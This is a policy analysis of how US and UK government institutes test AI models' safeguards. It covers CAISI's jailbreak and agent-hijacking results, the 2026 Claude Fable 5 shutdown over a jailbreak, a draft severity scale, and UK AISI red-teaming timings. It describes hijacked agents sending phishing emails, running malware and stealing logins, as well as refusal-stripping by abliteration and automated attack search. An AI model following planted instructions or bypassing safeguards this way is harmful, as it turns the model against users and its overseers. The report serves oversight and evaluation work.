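For the jailbreak test, the staff combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. In the hijacking test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

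A gap as wide as 94% to 8% probably reflects a real difference between the models. But the 8% is a poor guide to how well the American models would resist a skilled attacker. Their developers may well have trained them to resist a common jailbreaking technique, and UK AISI reported three months later that it had jailbroken every system it had tested.

The comparison also mixed different kinds of product. People use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through hosted services, where the operator can add filters. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can run them without such filters. When the centre tested DeepSeek and other Chinese models in 2026, it ran the weights on its own servers, and NIST warned that the companies' hosted services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. If the centre used the same set-up in 2025, its results show what a business could expect from hosting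 DeepSeek's models itself, but DeepSeek's app might behave differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, is the closest match to DeepSeek's models, but the headline figure doesn't include a separate result for it.

The centre reported that one US model did similar work for 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5-mini, the smaller version of GPT-5. A buyer who only wants the work done may not mind using a smaller model, but comparing one pair of models can't show that American models are cheaper in general, so the finding needed more careful treatment than it got.

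Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But MeriTalk reported that the centre itself called the results preliminary and said that including a model did not imply endorsement. The marketing firm Winsome Marketing argued on its blog that the centre's mandate predetermined the conclusion, because the AI Action Plan had directed the centre to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. This is a fair point about which models the centre chose to examine, but it doesn't explain why R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests. The more likely bias is omission, since the centre had no similar instruction to publicise the failures of American models.

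### What the 2026 assessments added

The centre's next major DeepSeek report differed from its earlier findings on cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US match on price and performance, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The centre was evidently still willing to publish a result unfavourable to American companies. But the report included no jailbreak or hijacking results for V4.

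The centre also checked DeepSeek's own figures, which showed V4 performing as well as American models released about two months earlier. In the centre's tests, some of them private, V4 matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Staff had committed to their benchmarks in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that made V4 look bad.

To combine the benchmarks, the centre borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

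1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Fitting this formula to many models and tasks at once puts them all on one scale. The centre then adjusts the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

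This gives officials a shared measure of capability that they can keep using when the benchmarks change. They have no measure as good for safeguards, where the centre still reports separate percentages for each test.

The July assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, covered safeguards, and its tests were considerably better than the DeepSeek tests appear to have been, judging by their published summary. To test for hijacking, staff planted 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. They chose the most effective attack for each model on one set of scenarios and scored it on another. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

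This automated search builds on the centre's January 2025 hijacking study. For that study, NIST used AgentDojo, a test framework that researchers at ETH Zurich had made public. By 2026 the centre had a private hijacking benchmark and could generate new attacks in an ordinary assessment.

The jailbreak test used 30 openly malicious cyber requests and the best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests even when jailbroken. Staff also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, which avoids counting a useless answer as a dangerous one. The best jailbreak tended to reduce that detail. With only 30 requests, a single answer changes the result by more than three percentage points.

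Staff then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. The tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and the model never refused, even though each could run to 300 messages. A model can therefore do well on a jailbreak test and still help an attacker who doesn't reveal a motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though the centre didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

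NIST acknowledges that jailbreak tests have a more basic limit for open-weight models. Someone running such a model on their own computers can remove its tendency to refuse requests, for example with a technique called abliteration, and then needs no jailbreak. A rule that set a minimum jailbreak-resistance score for these models would not address this easier route to misuse.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and the centre published its assessment about five weeks later, on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the centre found GLM-5.3 to be "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. Five weeks is quick for a government report, but Z.ai had already published the weights, and nobody can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it.

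### From findings to guidance and purchasing

The centre's findings have had a clearer effect on its own tests than on anyone's obligations. Under its first name, it drafted guidance in July 2024 and again in January 2025 on how developers should manage the misuse of powerful models. In both drafts, it told developers to have red teams try to get past safeguards, but it set no score for a model to reach. Later documents deal mostly with method. In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. AI 800-4 covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release.

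The most practical recent guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which the centre wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might do something unauthorised during training or testing. They include monitoring agents, checking that the monitors work, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. A company could tell whether it had done these things, and an inspector could check some of them from records.

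However, jailbreaks would generally fall outside this guidance's central definition. A "control incident" involves "uninstructed" actions, which the agencies define as those that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. If an attacker jailbreaks an agent and orders it to break into a network, the agent is following instructions. The distinction makes sense for studying agents that exceed their orders, but a company could follow the guidance carefully and still have no agreed practice for reporting jailbreaks.

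The centre's latest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), describes a method for measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI model improves what a person can do. Regulators would need such a method to judge how much danger a jailbreak adds beyond what existing tools already allow. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, so the final version will take some time.

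Federal purchasing may offer a faster way to give the centre's tests some force, because agencies don't need a new law to refuse to buy a model. In 2026 the centre signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government. The centre will support evaluations at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. Companies want government customers, so they would have a reason to meet a minimum result on the centre's hijacking tests if the General Services Administration required one. There is no good public evidence that the agency has done so.

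### A year without stable leadership

The administration hired a new director for the centre in April 2026 and fired them within days. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned in July. An official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in November.

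Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger part in running the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

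The Associated Press also reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" and that Congress had begun asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped. The centre's news page doesn't show a complete halt. It lists the GLM-5.3 assessment from September and the incident guidance from October, both published before the story. The draft on uplift came out two weeks after the story.

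A halt in reports on American models would fit both accounts better. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are all Chinese, and the AI Action Plan specifically calls for evaluations of Chinese models to be public. The news page also lists joint work with UK AISI, dated between the two GLM reports, so the centre hadn't withdrawn from all other testing. But if it now keeps its findings on American safeguards private, legislators have less information than they did in November 2024, when they could read that publicly available jailbreaks had bypassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards.

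Critics of the White House link fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The centre has no power of its own, so a warning about a model may count for more if it reaches the people who can act on it, as it could in the government's June 2026 decision on Fable 5. But those people can also withhold the warning from everyone else.

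The centre was never well protected from politics. Lutnick was using its work to promote American AI a year before the reported move. A commitment to publish test results on a fixed schedule, whichever country the model came from, would protect its independence better than moving the staff back to the Commerce Department. Congress largely determines whether the centre gets more money, whatever the White House wants. OpenAI has also asked for more funding and support for the centre, which suggests that at least one company it tests doesn't see it as a threat.

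### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of this by writing the centre into law. Committees in both chambers approved bills to do so in 2024, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, but neither became law. The current Senate bill, S. 3952, will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. IFP also wants Congress to increase the centre's funding and pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to support NIST.

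A statute would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to close the centre or change its purpose, but it wouldn't necessarily give the centre more access to models. Both 2024 bills kept testing voluntary, so a company could still have refused to hand over a model.

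## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. The AI model had been public for three days. Congress had never passed a law on when officials may stop a model's release, and the agencies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, and by then OpenAI had restricted its next release at the government's request.

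### The executive order of 2 June

The dispute grew out of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and finance companies so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access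 to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency would lead the work, and they only had to consult NIST, which houses the US centre. The order also set no standard for safeguards. A model's cyber capabilities would determine whether it was covered, regardless of how well its developer had protected it. Since the framework wasn't due until 1 August, a company releasing a model in June had no finished procedure to follow.

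### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak.

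Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* recall officials telling the company that the release would be the first test case for the new order. It is unclear what passing would have involved, because the agencies had barely started on the framework.

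Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

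On 12 June, at about 1 p.m. in Washington, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A source at the company told Axios that officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

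The letter also covered "deemed exports". Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States, so the restriction applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Americans could still have used the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos, according to Defense One (2026).

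### Who assessed the report

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review of the decision had taken place and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Kessler also denied that the decision rested on a phone call. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

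When a committee member asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the US centre. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, officials briefed the centre's head, Chris Fall, on the model's capabilities, and his staff apparently tested it days before the shutdown but had little influence on the decision. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the model was already offline. Nothing public shows that the centre's testers assessed Amazon's report before Lutnick sent his letter.

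Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the NSA had verified the jailbreak. Checking that a jailbreak works takes much less work than assessing how much danger it adds, and the NSA had less than a day between Jassy's call and the ultimatum. The agency also had a stake in the answer, since it had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

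Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and "no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has advised the government on export controls, made a similar complaint in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). More staff would surely have helped, but the government already employed people who could test the model, and some of them had apparently just tested it. No rule required Lutnick to get a written finding from them first.

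### What the jailbreak proved

Amazon's report isn't public, so outsiders know its contents mainly from Anthropic and from people Anthropic shared it with. Anthropic says the bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same work to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All of the models Anthropic tried, at least eight, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, attackers could already get the answers in Amazon's report from other models, and barring foreigners from Fable 5 couldn't prevent them from getting those answers.

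Many security specialists agreed. Moussouris read the report and called the government's response a "misread of the research paper". She said the researchers had used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, and discussed no new ones in real software. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter. The signatories, quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". Defenders had been joking since launch day that Fable 5 refused to do basic security work.

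The government's best argument is that a gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more dangerous than the same gap in a weaker model's, even if the first people to use it obtained only harmless answers. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. Officials believed that the jailbreak had opened up Fable 5's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, argued that a bypass of the safeguards on a cyberweapon would almost certainly be serious.

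Anthropic's comparison with weaker models only partly answers this, because it shows that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy but not how Fable 5 would have done on a hard task with the same technique. To find out, testers would have to try the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find and compare the results with those of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it has given no details of any such test. The government, which was shutting down the product, hasn't published evidence for its side either.

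Anthropic's description of the finding was also a little too mild by the company's own categories. It called what the bypass unlocked "routine defensive cybersecurity work" and placed it in the safety margin, but it lists developing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Defenders do write code to demonstrate a flaw, often to check that a repair works, and such code needn't be a usable weapon, but that one answer still came close to something the safeguards were meant to stop.

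### The argument about Anthropic's conduct

The government also complained about Anthropic's reaction. Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks found the refusal inconsistent for a company that presented itself as safety-minded and had, he said, lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Another official told Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen.

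A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had never refused to fix a problem and that officials had given it no details in the first call. But Anthropic's executives argued that day that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same. An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon may well have heard this as a refusal.

Trust between Anthropic and the government was already poor. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and the company then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Nolan (2026) points out in *How a warning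 from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

The Pentagon had separately labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any link. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that restrictions on exporting frontier models might sometimes be justified, but he questioned whether national security was the real motive. The secrecy of the decision makes his suspicion hard to test. A published finding on the jailbreak would at least have let other specialists judge whether the jailbreak alone could justify the order.

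### A new classifier and a negotiated return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. If the accounts are accurate, the government was negotiating over much the same rule that a tester would have removed from a draft bill.

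Anthropic instead trained a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks in general or rule out success through repeated attempts. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how much more often. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report, so unless Opus 4.8 also refuses, a user may get much the same answer. The new classifier makes sense if the technique could have unlocked Fable 5's greater abilities. Anthropic maintains that it couldn't, in which case the classifier mostly served to satisfy the government.

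The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong people. It removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

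This time the US centre's testers took part before the decision. They tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The centre appears not to have published a report, so outsiders cannot see how it tested them or what it found. If Anthropic has described the verdict fairly, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the government to shut the model down.

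In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* quotes Lutnick as writing that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests a form of licensing, which the government had ruled out four weeks earlier.

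### Anthropic's severity scale

Officials called the jailbreak serious and Anthropic called it minor, but neither could cite a shared standard for severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

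An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level, which the assessor may then raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include an especially dangerous answer, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others. If the jailbreak scores zero on the first axis, capability gain, scoring stops at CJS-0.

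Amazon's report shows how much depends on that first axis. The table has two assessments of the report. The first is based on Anthropic's account, and the second assumes the technique could have unlocked Fable 5's full abilities.

| Axis | What the assessor asks | On Anthropic's account | If the technique unlocked full abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0, because weaker models could do the same | High, perhaps the maximum of 4 |
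| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | Not scored | Probably above 0, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill does a working attack take? | Not scored | Unclear from the public accounts |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Not scored | Low if Amazon kept it confidential, higher if others found it too |
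| Level | | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, depending on the other scores |

The government and Anthropic could therefore have used the same scale in June and still disagreed. But they would have known to ask the testers whether the technique could get Fable 5 to do something that no widely available model can do. The US centre was well placed to answer that question because it already measures models with their safeguards switched off.

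Anthropic drafted the scale while defending itself over a jailbreak that the scale would rate at its lowest level. The floor rule limits how far a company can talk down a bad score, but it offers little protection if the company scores capability gain at zero and so never scores the other axes. The draft doesn't make clear whether anyone can raise the level after scoring has stopped, and it names no outside body to do the scoring. Comparing a jailbroken model with weaker ones is still a sensible test, and an independent team could repeat it if the company shared the evidence. Amazon's involvement helps a little because it reported the jailbreak, but Amazon also owns part of Anthropic.

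Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks, and has invited other developers to join. It has also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. Some large companies support the scale, but it is still a proposal, and there is no clear sign yet that a government or another developer has formally adopted it.

### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody can read

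OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI instead gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that OpenAI did this at the government's request, in consultation with the White House's science and cyber offices. Transformer reports that the US centre was again only peripherally involved.

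OpenAI went along with this but said that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The delay was short, and no public document explained what OpenAI had to show to end it.

The voluntary framework should have explained this. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

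The government has good reason to keep the NSA's test tasks secret, but it could publish how serious a jailbreak must be before it intervenes, how much notice a company gets and how the company can appeal. Without these rules, a developer can't be sure in advance that it complies, and nobody outside the government can check that it treats competitors alike.

### Whether this is licensing

Trump's order disclaims licensing, and OpenAI agreed to limit its release. The administration would also have had trouble creating a formal permit system by decree. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block one with no plausible basis in statute.

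Even the single letter to Anthropic may have exceeded the government's legal authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed the powers behind it for AI systems that the public uses online. Harvard Law Review also finds that the export rules fit the case poorly. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the list of controlled items, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

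The argument for calling the arrangement licensing is that the government can restrict the models of companies that refuse to go along with it. Kessler told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the path in the June order. The Fable 5 letter gave them good reason to believe him. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, argued within days that the United States now had a licensing regime and didn't want to admit it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded in August that no single step had created such a regime but that together the steps amounted to one. It added that experts across the political spectrum had described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

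They are largely right about the effect, since a company with a model at Mythos's level would take a considerable risk by releasing it over the government's objection. But an ordinary licensing system gives applicants published conditions, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal, and this one gives them none of those in public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* therefore called it the worst version of licensing. Anthropic nevertheless wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that Congress sets out in law and that is based on technical facts.

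Under an Atlantic Council proposal for such a process, the US centre would review models, and the export control bureau could restrict one only after the centre issued a written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. In the Fable 5 case, the written finding would have mattered much more than the expiry date, because someone would have had to state how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. The shutdown lasted 19 days, so the expiry date wouldn't have shortened it.

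Giving the centre this role could also discourage companies from showing it unreleased models, which they currently do by choice, because its findings could get a product shut down. The day after the order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress similarly predicted that companies might become less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government (Ma, 2026, *It's not a jailbreak*). Anthropic has since promised to share more, but it did so while trying to get its models back.

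## The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI tests frontier models by attacking them before their release. Until recently, its chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, which gave British testers a more direct route to the head of government than their American counterparts had in June 2026. But the institute can't make a company hand over a model, fix it or delay its release.

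### A start-up inside a ministry

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June and found that the science ministry employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. The taskforce recruited from companies and universities. That November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, gave it more work on crime and national security, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

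The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is legally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff work for ministers, but it says it was otherwise designed "like a startup in the government". It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. It can also give outside researchers more than £15 million in grants. It pays less than AI companies do, but its senior researchers have included people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

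Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, held the technology post and the advisory post at the same time, so she could tell the Prime Minister what her colleagues had found without going through several layers of officials. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

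Other people still connect the testers to Downing Street. The new taskforce sits in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names its head as Ollie Ilott, UK AISI's first director. Henry de Zoete, who now runs the institute with Nate Burnikell, advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI. But these connections depend on who holds which job, and no law requires a minister to consult the testers before acting on a jailbreak.

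Leung's double role also had a drawback. As adviser she worked on economic growth as well as security, and the AI minister credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. An official who wants AI companies to invest in Britain may find it awkward to publish bad news about their products. There is no evidence that Leung held anything back, but a body more independent of ministers would face less suspicion.

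### How the testers time a jailbreak

UK AISI's specialists test safeguards by posing as attackers and counting the hours of expert work needed to find a universal jailbreak for a category of requests, such as biological misuse. They stop counting only when the jailbroken model's answers are nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

The testers then share the weakness with the developer. In OpenAI's account of its work with the institute, the testers attacked, the company strengthened its safeguards, and the cycle repeated. Repeated testing is more useful to a company than a single score at the end, but it complicates the measurement, because by the later rounds the testers know the system well and may need fewer hours than a newcomer.

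Companies give UK AISI different levels of access because each negotiates its own agreement. Google DeepMind, for example, has expanded its collaboration with the institute through a research agreement. The institute also publishes research on attack methods, which lets other testers check and build on its work.

### The fortyfold difference

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. The testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried to break, but the time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, for which companies have stronger safeguards than for most other subjects. The testers used a publicly known weakness to break the first system's safeguards but needed a new attack for the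 second.

Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, which the report rounds to "~40x". The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That goes further than the evidence, because the report doesn't name the two systems, or show that one company made both or that the second replaced the first. The gap could partly be a difference between two developers.

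Chance could also account for some of it. Suppose a tester is equally likely to succeed in any minute of searching, however long the search has already lasted. If two systems were equally hard to break, the probability that the second search would take at least *r* times as long as the first would be

1 / (1 + *r*).

For *r* = 42 that is 1/43, or about 2.3%, so luck alone probably didn't produce the gap. But its true size is very uncertain, since under the same assumption the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average search times runs from about 1.1 to more than 1,600. The assumption is probably too pessimistic, because skilled testers make steady progress rather than waiting for a lucky hit. One test used a public weakness and the other a new attack, which also suggests a real difference. Even so, one search per system is too little data to support a figure as precise as "fortyfold".

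The 10-minute result depended on somebody having already published an exploitable weakness. Otherwise, the same safeguards might have lasted for hours, and the second system's might have been broken in minutes if somebody had leaked the attack on it. The time experts need therefore depends on what attackers currently know as well as how good the safeguards are, so a regulator would have to repeat the test as attacks spread.

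Other comparisons by the institute's testers help put the figure in context. The ratios for companies and types of request come from rough timings in Davies's talk. He also compared open-weight with closed models in the talk's summary.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | 42 |
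| One model, different types of request | 10 minutes for other harms | 5 hours for biological misuse | 30 |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Open-weight and closed models | Open-weight | Closed | 15 |

The variation within one model is nearly as large as the fortyfold gap between the two models. That figure would badly mislead legislators who took it as a general rate of progress. The AI Security Institute warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and requests one measures.

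The institute used results from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan, to compare each model's score on a hard science test with its resistance to attack. Differences in score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so legislators can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. According to the institute, resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. This less famous finding may be the most useful one for lawmakers, because rules can influence that effort.

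Strong safeguards on the best models mainly give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, a period the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". A more recent comparison on the institute's website suggests that this period is short for cyberattacks. The Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to 10 months through most of 2025. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so even perfect safeguards on a closed one might delay a determined attacker by only about half a year, though that can be long enough to repair a great deal of software.

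### Weaknesses that companies fixed

The institute's findings have most clearly affected the products it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), citing the science ministry's annual report, write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's testers have identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. OpenAI said in 2025 that the British team had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how the company enforced its policies or trained its classifiers.

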